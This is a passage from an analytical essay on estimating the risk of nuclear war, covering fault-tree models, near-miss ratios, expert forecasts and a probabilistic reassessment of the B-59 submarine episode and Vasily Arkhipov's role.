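Lundgren estimates a 44.3% chance of nuclear war from crises and mishaps combined during the forty-four years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. An alternative calculation, which allows for bad luck in the number of crises and for a conventional war turning nuclear, gives 60.9%, or 2.1% a year. Both estimates already take into account that no war happened. Lundgren also halved or doubled all seven main assumptions behind the 44.3% estimate. It fell to 7.3% when every change was optimistic and rose to 91.2% when every change was pessimistic. He insists that this range doesn't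 justify believing whatever one likes, but it does mean that we can't determine from his data whether the Cold War was fairly safe or we were very lucky to survive it.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, study false alarms in more detail using a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a system might fail. The failure is at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it, joined by "and" where several must happen together and by "or" where any one is enough. Here, the failure is the United States or Russia launching its missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

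For a false alarm to lead to a nuclear launch in the American system, a warning sensor must first report an attack. Such reports led to between 43 and 255 conferences among the duty officers each year from 1977 to 1983. A different kind of sensor must then seem to confirm the report, which happened twice in some of those years and not at all in others. The officers must take the threat seriously enough to brief the president, and the president must decide to fire. During a crisis the system needs less confirmation, so Barrett and colleagues treat crises separately. Following Hellman, they use 2% as the most likely value for the yearly chance of a crisis, and they assume a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days.

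In 10,000 runs of the model, with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, the median chance of an accidental war of this kind was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. The 90% range was 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

No American president is known to have received such a briefing because of a false alarm, and no leader has ever launched missiles because of one. For events like these, Barrett and colleagues use the same method as the simple model above, starting by treating all probabilities as equally likely. This gives a leader who has faced one serious false alarm without firing a one in three chance of firing at the next. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but warn that they left out other ways the system could fail.

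Assuming fewer false alarms lowered the model's estimate of the risk by less than one might expect. Fewer alarms mean fewer occasions on which officers correctly dismissed one, so the estimated chance that they will dismiss the next one also falls, which partly offsets the reduction in risk.

They also checked their results against history. There was no accidental war in the 37 years their model covers, which at the usual statistical standard rules out an average risk above about 8% a year. They admit that this is a very lenient test. Their comparisons of the risk under different conditions are probably more reliable than their estimates of the total risk. For example, they estimate that moving each country's missile submarines far from the other's coast, to give leaders more time, would cut the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3%.

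### Near misses per accident

One could estimate the chance of war using the ratio of near misses to accidents in industries that have had many of both. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, does this in *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. Industrial studies have found between 50 and 100 near misses for every accident, and other surveys have found 300, 600 or even 3,000. Turchin chooses 100 because he expects the most dangerous kind of near miss to account for most of the risk. He thinks there is now about one near miss a year across all types of global catastrophe, including pandemics, and concludes that a catastrophe could well happen in the next 50 to 100 years.

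In the terms used above, this sets w at 1%. The chance that 40 nuclear near misses would lead to at least one war is then about a third, so our survival is unremarkable. But Turchin also believes that we know of only about one near miss in ten. If there were 400, the chance of avoiding war would be only 1.8%, and so he writes that we live in an improbable world. The improbability comes entirely from holding the ratio at 100 to 1. If there have been 400 near misses and no war, the natural conclusion is that the ratio is higher for nuclear weapons.

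A commenter tried Turchin's method with different inputs. If the world spends 63 years of each century in a cold war, with one near miss a year and one nuclear winter per 100 near misses, the chance of a nuclear winter is 63% per century. With one near miss every ten years and one nuclear winter per 3,000 near misses, it is 0.21%. Both sets of inputs are within the range Turchin quotes or allows, so the method can give answers that differ by a factor of 300.

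Factories can work out how often a near miss becomes an accident because they know how many accidents they have had. The deeper problem with borrowing their ratios is that no near miss has led to nuclear war, so we can't calculate the ratio for nuclear war in the same way, and that ratio is what we want to find out.

### Declining to guess, and guessing anyway

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled what may be the largest list of nuclear incidents, with sixty entries, and sorted the ways a war could start into fourteen scenarios. They chose not to calculate a probability because they would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree completely about this. Some historians argue that many incidents came close, and others that none has come close since 1945. They illustrate the difficulty with the conflicting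 accounts of what happened on the Soviet submarine B-59.

If each of the sixty incidents on their list had carried Galef's 25% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been less than one in twenty million. Most of them must have been much less dangerous than that, whatever the risk was in 1962.

Spencer Graves has proposed estimating the probability anyway. He would list the incidents, model the time between them, and then have someone estimate how likely each would be to lead to war if it happened again. When a critic called this last step rank speculation, Graves replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible. He is right about governments, which have to act on some estimate whether or not they write it down. But Baum and colleagues do not treat the probability as negligible. They call their list a first step towards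 a number and think that a number produced now would probably be badly wrong.

Hellman now prefers a rougher method that needs no fault tree. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he argues that a risk of 10% a year is too high, since the chance of sixty years without nuclear war would then have been less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1% a year is too low because it would mean the world could continue as it is for about a thousand years. He would expect about fifteen crises like the Cuban one in that time, and he doubts that we would survive them all. He therefore estimates the risk at 1% a year, give or take a factor of three.

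The upper limit is sound if survival counts as evidence, but the lower limit depends on w. If a crisis like the Cuban one has a 10% chance of becoming a war, the lowest figure Hellman thinks plausible, we would survive all fifteen about a fifth of the time. At Bundy's 1%, we would survive them all 86% of the time, and 0.1% a year would look too high.

Forecasters with good records have also estimated the risk. In March 2022, eight of them gave the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within a month. The highest answer was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Group figures look more sensible, perhaps because averaging hides such disagreement. Another forecasting project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022 at 0.35%. In *Can Humanity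 Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. Their median answer was 5%, according to the Belfer Center, which is about 0.24% a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 method | first use of a nuclear weapon in a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% |
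| Hellman, 2020 | full-scale nuclear war | about 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | median 0.9%, mean 2% |
| Lundgren | nuclear war during the Cold War | 1.3% or 2.1% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues | at least ten million deaths by 2045 | about 0.24% |

Several of these estimates are close to 1% a year, but they are not independent. Barrett and colleagues borrow Hellman's crisis rate, but count only one route to war where he counts them all. More importantly, anyone who starts with very little idea of the risk and learns that about eighty years have passed without a war will estimate roughly one in eighty a year. Sandberg got 1.4% in the same way, from seventy years without a war. The experts' lower figure may reflect real knowledge of how governments behave,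 or confidence that comes from never having seen a crisis end in nuclear war.

### Who gets onto the list

Historians can count only the close calls they have heard about. The story of B-59 took more than thirty years to come out. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, presumes that the real number of close calls is higher than public sources show. The people involved usually have good reasons to keep quiet.

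Secret archives open slowly, so the list is more complete for the 1960s than for the 2010s, and the world would appear to be getting safer even if it wasn't. Barrett and colleagues used data on American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 because the command that runs the warning system had published no figures since the mid-1980s. Nearly all the incidents on Phillips's list are American, and Lundgren simply doubled the number to account for the Soviet side.

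Close calls missing from the list need not mean that the danger is greater than the list implies, as accidents with nuclear weapons show. The Pentagon recognises 32 serious accidents, but the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the actual number is probably in the hundreds, according to Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on near misses. None of them caused a nuclear explosion. The rule used above puts the chance of an explosion in the next accident at 1 in 34 if there have been 32 accidents, and at 1 in 302 if there have been 300. Counting the hidden accidents raises the estimated frequency of accidents but lowers the estimated chance that each one causes an explosion, and the two changes almost cancel.

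If someone is sure how dangerous each incident was, undiscovered incidents add their full risk to the total. Suppose historians knew of only ten crises out of twenty. A person certain that w, the chance of a crisis leading to war, was 25% should raise their estimate of the annual risk from 3.4% to 6.4%. A person with no firm view of w should raise it from 1.1% to 1.2%.

The incidents on the list are also unrepresentative. An incident is more likely to become famous if it has a frightening moment and someone who stayed calm, and writers who collect close calls choose the ones that sound closest. Unknown incidents are probably duller on average, such as a faulty sensor that an officer dismissed within a minute, so it would be wrong to assume they were as dangerous as the famous ones. There may be exceptions, since governments have the most reason to hide the most embarrassing incidents. Witnesses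 can also distort the record. Hellman warns that participants in the Cuban crisis sometimes had motives to play down the risk and sometimes to exaggerate it.

### How people read a near miss

People tend to judge near misses by how they ended. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in experiments published in 2008. They asked people, some of whom worked for NASA, to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners. He made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in a third survived a fault he had failed to investigate only because of the chance position of the sun. People rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success.

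With Matthew Cronin, they later found that people whose imagined house had come through earlier hurricanes undamaged were less inclined to buy flood insurance. A reminder of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that had fallen on a neighbour's car, counteracted this.

It can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss, because in the model above a crisis that ends peacefully should lower our estimate of w. But it should also raise our estimate of P, and it is a mistake to forget this or to credit the people in charge with an outcome they didn't control. Arms Control Wonk (2013) compares nuclear history with aviation and makes the same complaint. Crash investigators reassemble a wrecked plane to find out what went wrong, while scholars of nuclear deterrence have mostly ignored its apparent failures.

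In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas goes further. He argues that some nuclear crises ended peacefully partly through luck, because the people in charge did not control everything that mattered, and that scholars and officials who overlook this become too confident that they can manage the next one. If he is right, w changes from one crisis to another. Leaders who take ten peaceful endings as proof of their skill may run risks in the next crisis that they would have avoided in the first.

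People can also learn the right lesson. After 1962 Washington and Moscow set up the "hotline", a direct communications link, so that their leaders could reach each other quickly in a crisis. In his handout, Hellman notes that only the first of his three potential triggers for a Cuban crisis led to one. That might mean governments had learned from the crisis, though the fact that the other two triggers happened at all might suggest otherwise. He decided that these points roughly cancelled out and left his estimate at one in three.

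## How the submarine episode is used in arguments about risk

Officials who credit their own skill for a peaceful ending find near misses reassuring. Most people who write about the submarine B-59 want to challenge this view, but they draw different lessons from the episode, and some of those lessons depend on much stronger assumptions than others.

### What people take from it

The most popular lesson is that one man saved the world. On 27 October 2017, the 55th anniversary of the incident, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, gave Vasily Arkhipov's family $50,000 and its first annual award. According to the institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017), he "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" by using a veto. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called him "arguably the most important person in modern history" and said that without him the day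 would have been the anniversary of World War III. Arkhipov's daughter Elena said her father never thought of his actions as heroic.

Tegmark's remark treats every step from the submarine to a world war as certain. Popular Science's *A few small goofs nearly threw the world into nuclear war* describes those steps. The torpedo destroys the aircraft carrier *Randolph*, its loss triggers the American plan for total retaliation, thousands of warheads are launched, and the Soviets reply. The EA Forum topic page *Vasili Arkhipov* is slightly more careful, crediting him with "likely averting" a large-scale war.

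Others take the episode as proof that deterrence survived by luck. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, concludes that the world avoided a nuclear war on 27 October because chance had put Arkhipov on that boat. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, surveys six decades of scholarship and lists good luck and a last-minute compromise among the reasons for the peaceful ending.

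Theodore Voorhees, a lawyer, argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* that there was never a real danger of war, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were equally determined to avoid one and powerful enough at home to make sure of it. The writer Andrew Cockburn found this convincing but doubted that it would persuade most historians, who think the world was on the brink. Sherwin disagreed with Voorhees but helped him find a publisher, as a reviewer recalls in a 2020 review of the book for History News Network.

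Sherwin's argument doesn't establish how large the risk was. If the outcome depended on who happened to be aboard, luck played a part, but a war could still have been very unlikely. Similarly, a driver who avoids a crash because a tyre holds has been lucky, even if such tyres fail only once in a thousand trips.

A third kind of argument counts the episode as one of several close calls. The student essay *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, for example, assigns B-59 and three other incidents a 50% risk each, which makes the chance of getting through all four 6.25%. Lowering the submarine's risk to 4% would nearly double that chance, to 12%.

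The same essay also uses the submarine to illustrate the claim that we see only lucky histories. At most, that claim means we can't infer from the peaceful ending that the danger was small. It doesn't show that the danger was large. One commenter on the essay concluded that escalation must be much easier than we think. That doesn't follow for B-59, because estimates of how the Americans would have reacted come from documents and judgement, not from a count of past escalations that selection could have distorted.

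Toby Ord's *The Precipice* presents the missile crisis as a time when humanity stood on the edge of destruction, and Ord reviewed the history of close calls. Yet he puts the chance that nuclear war and the famine after it will end humanity in the next century at only 1 in 1,000, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. He thinks wars between great powers contribute more, over one percentage point of existential risk this century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. If he thought a full-scale nuclear war had even a one in ten chance of happening in that time, his 1 in 1,000 would mean that only one such war in a hundred killed everyone. Because the other ninety-nine would leave survivors, someone can find the close calls frightening and still have little use for the argument that nobody would be left to notice a bad outcome.

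### From the torpedo to a general war

Without Arkhipov, the submarine episode would have led to a general nuclear war only if four things are true: the account of Savitsky calling for the torpedo is right, the crew would have fired it, the Americans would have answered with nuclear weapons, and the exchange would have grown into a general war. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps happened, and all the numbers are illustrative.

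| Step | Low | Middle | High | Chance of war if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account is right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5% to 6.8% |
| The crew fires without Arkhipov | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3% to 8.8% |
| The Americans answer with nuclear weapons | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3% to 6.0% |
| The exchange becomes general | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3% to 6.0% |
| All four multiplied together | 0.2% | 4% | 40% | |

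The highest estimate is 224 times the lowest, although none of the inputs is absurd. Someone could make the episode sound terrifying or trivial by choosing slightly high or slightly low values at all four steps. But the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each step is equally likely to have its low, middle or high value, independently of the others, the average over all 81 combinations is 5.6%.

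The second step matters most. Its high value is seven times its low one, about the same spread as the last two steps produce together. The witnesses also differ on this step. In Vadim Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed himself, so the torpedo would probably not have been fired even without Arkhipov. In Ryurik Ketov's account, Arkhipov had to calm him. If the two accounts are equally likely to be true, and the chance of firing is 10% under Orlov's and 50% under Ketov's, the average is the 30% in the middle column.

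The disputed rule that three officers had to consent also matters, because if it was real, taking Arkhipov off the boat would have removed a veto as well as a calm voice. The forum post *Arkhipov & the submarine B-59’s missile* accepts the rule, but concedes that it is unclear whether Savitsky had a brief outburst or wanted to follow orders as he understood them.

The calculation leaves out accidents. Joseph Bouchard, a naval captain who studied the American side of these encounters, thought an accidental torpedo launch was the biggest danger, according to Burr and Blanton. A 1% chance of an accidental nuclear shot would add 0.25 percentage points to the middle estimate, or more if the Americans could not tell that it was an accident.

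### How the Americans might have answered

None of the existing documents on the third step describes this situation. President Eisenhower had given a few top commanders, including the one responsible for the Atlantic, advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that Eisenhower tightened the wording several times so that nobody would assume this authority through accident or misinformation. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president.

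The permission did cover the sea. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* summarises a 1957 authorisation that included the defence of American forces in international waters. But it applied only to attacks on "major" forces, not to "minor" incidents, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity". Their orders appear, mostly redacted, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. The released papers suggest that Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

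So the target would have mattered, because a carrier with its escorts might well have counted as a major force, but a single destroyer might not. Slaughter remembered the torpedo tubes pointing at the destroyer *Cony*. In either case, commanders in the Atlantic could probably have reached Washington, which would have left the decision with Kennedy. He had already worried about the submarines on 24 October, when his advisers discussed the signalling charges. His brother Robert noted that those minutes seemed to be the president's time of greatest worry.

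The clearest evidence that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons concerns Cuba itself. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy on 2 November that if the Cubans used nuclear weapons against an American invasion, American forces would respond "at once in overwhelming nuclear force against military targets". This supports a fairly high value for the third step. The implication for the fourth is less clear, because Taylor was describing strikes on military targets in the invasion area, not an attack on the Soviet Union.

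The big war plan supports the opposite view. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum written for Taylor a year before the crisis, describes an alert force of nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons. The full force, ready in 28 hours, had about 3,400 weapons. The memorandum describes the plan as essentially a second-strike plan, probably unsuited to the Berlin crisis of that year. If Kennedy had wanted to do more than hunt submarines with nuclear depth charges, he might have had few options between that and very little. But none of these documents shows that a nuclear torpedo at sea would have triggered the plan, although Popular Science assumes it would have, and Burr finds the relationship between the plan and the advance permissions unclear.

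Nobody knows how the Soviets would have replied either. Their leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war, though Burr points out that this may have been for foreign audiences. On 17 October a council that advised the Joint Chiefs predicted that Moscow would not start a general war over Cuba, and might react with small-scale actions at sea. Its members did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. A value near the middle seems reasonable for the last step, mostly because there is so little evidence for a higher or lower one.

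### With Arkhipov aboard

Even if the 4% were exactly right, it would be the chance of a general war if Arkhipov had not been aboard. The chance of war that day was different, because he had been aboard since the submarine left port.

Suppose that with Arkhipov aboard the chance of the crew firing was 3% instead of 30%. If the other three steps are unchanged, the chance of war through this route falls to about 0.4%. Adding the risk from an accidental shot brings the total to 0.6%, two-fifths of which comes from accidents. Someone multiplying the risks of a list of near misses should use a figure like this for B-59, because the 4% describes a crisis without Arkhipov aboard.

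Sherwin might answer that Arkhipov's presence was itself luck, which is a reasonable point about the odds before the boats sailed. As the brigade's chief of staff, Arkhipov had to travel on one of the four boats. If each was equally likely, B-59 had a one in four chance of getting him, and the chance of war would have been 2.9%. If B-59 had a nine in ten chance of carrying him or someone who would have acted as he did, the chance of war would have been 0.7%. All these answers are correct, but for different moments and states of knowledge. It is a mistake to present the chance of war without Arkhipov as the danger the world was in.

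What he did was important even with this distinction. Lowering the chance of a general war from 3.75% to 0.375% is a reduction of 3.4 percentage points. If such a war would have killed a billion people, that reduction saved 34 million lives on average, and he would have been a good candidate for the award even if he had saved the world only in this statistical sense.

### Fragile system or working check

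People also draw opposite conclusions from somebody having stopped the launch. Some conclude that the world's safety depended on one man. Others conclude that a safeguard worked, since navies put several officers on such submarines so that one of them can stop a captain who loses his self-control.

Arkhipov's intervention doesn't show whether he was the only check on the captain or one of several. Suppose that each check works 70% of the time, independently of the others. An order to fire then gets through 30% of the time with one check and 0.8% of the time with four. In both cases the first check stops the order 70% of the time, so learning that it did is no evidence of how many others there were. Learning that three checks had failed before the fourth held would be much more alarming. That would happen only about 2% of the time, so we would have good reason to think that the checks were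 worse than we had assumed.

B-59 had several possible checks besides Arkhipov: the political officer, the special officer who looked after the nuclear torpedo, and Savitsky's second thoughts. The special officer on B-130 reportedly objected when his captain ordered the weapon prepared. The blocked stairway in Ketov's story was not a check, because nobody had put the signalling officer there to slow the captain down. The four men on B-59 were not independent checks, because they were all exhausted, in the same heat and hearing the same explosions. If they had all believed that the war had started, they could all have failed to prevent a launch.

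Orders could also weaken the checks on board a submarine. Burr and Blanton describe another submarine, B-75, which carried two nuclear torpedoes and had instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them. A captain who fired under those orders would have had much less reason to expect his officers to object. Another check came from Moscow, where the Soviet navy recalled B-75 after Kennedy announced the quarantine.

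Some incidents had no visible check against escalation. During the crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were putting nuclear warheads on missiles around one that was due for a test launch, and the base launched the test missile anyway. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the incident in *The Limits of Safety*, and Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) compares it with Arkhipov's. Vandenberg is arguably better evidence of a fragile system than B-59, because nobody intervened and the outcome depended on the Soviets not mistaking the launch for an attack.

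### Learning about it thirty years late

The public first heard about B-59 in 1995, by which time people had known for decades that the crisis ended peacefully. Similarly, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned almost thirty years after the crisis that about 162 Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba when the CIA believed there were none. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said that some of Kennedy's advisers had thought the risks were very great, and added, "We underestimated them."

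It can make sense to raise an estimate of a past danger long after surviving it. Suppose someone in 1994 thinks two kinds of crisis are equally likely. In dangerous crises, an incident like the one on B-59 happens 60% of the time, and half of these incidents lead to a war that kills everyone. In calm crises, such an incident happens 20% of the time, and one in ten leads to such a war. Nothing else can start a war in this example.

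Out of 1,000 dangerous crises, 300 end in war, 300 have an incident that ends peacefully, and 400 have no incident. Out of 1,000 calm crises, 20 end in war, 180 have an incident that ends peacefully, and 800 have no incident. The chance of war is therefore 30% in a dangerous crisis, 2% in a calm one, and 16% across all 2,000.

This person already knows that there was no war. Of the 1,680 crises that end peacefully, 700 are dangerous, so the estimate falls to 13.7%. When the story of B-59 comes out, the estimate rises to 19.5%, because 300 of the 480 peaceful crises with an incident are dangerous. The person would have reached the same answer after hearing about the incident and the peaceful ending on the same day in 1962, so the delay makes no difference by itself, provided that nobody counts survival twice.

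The disclosure need not raise the estimate, however. It depends on what the person was unsure about:

| What might differ between the two kinds of crisis | Before the outcome | Knowing there was no war | After learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common and how deadly incidents are, as above | 16% | 13.7% | 19.5% |
| Only how common they are (60% or 20%; one in ten leads to war) | 4% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
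| Only how deadly they are (half or one in ten leads to war; 40% of crises have one) | 12% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The last row describes someone who already expected Soviet captains to reach for nuclear torpedoes and was unsure only how such incidents tended to end. The submarine episode should mildly reassure this person, because it ended well. It should alarm someone who had assumed that Soviet captains would never reach for a nuclear torpedo.

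Selection barely alters the case for raising the estimate of the risk after learning about the submarine, although it makes incidents rarer in the histories that people survive to study. In the main example, incidents are three times as common in dangerous crises as in calm ones, but only 2.3 times as common when only crises that end peacefully are counted. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence about the risk would start in 1994 from even odds that the crisis was dangerous, multiply by 2.3, and reach an estimate of 21.6%. Someone who counts survival as evidence would reach 19.5%. They disagree about how to treat the peaceful ending, which both already knew about, but agree that the news from the submarine should raise the estimate and by what factor it should change the odds.

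A more important correction accounts for the chance that the story is wrong. Suppose that half of all real incidents eventually come to light, and that 5% of peaceful crises without a real incident still produce such a story, because memories are unreliable and journalists favor dramatic accounts. The estimate then rises from 13.7% to only 17.9%. Under the same assumptions, if no such story had ever come out, the estimate should have fallen to 12.8%.
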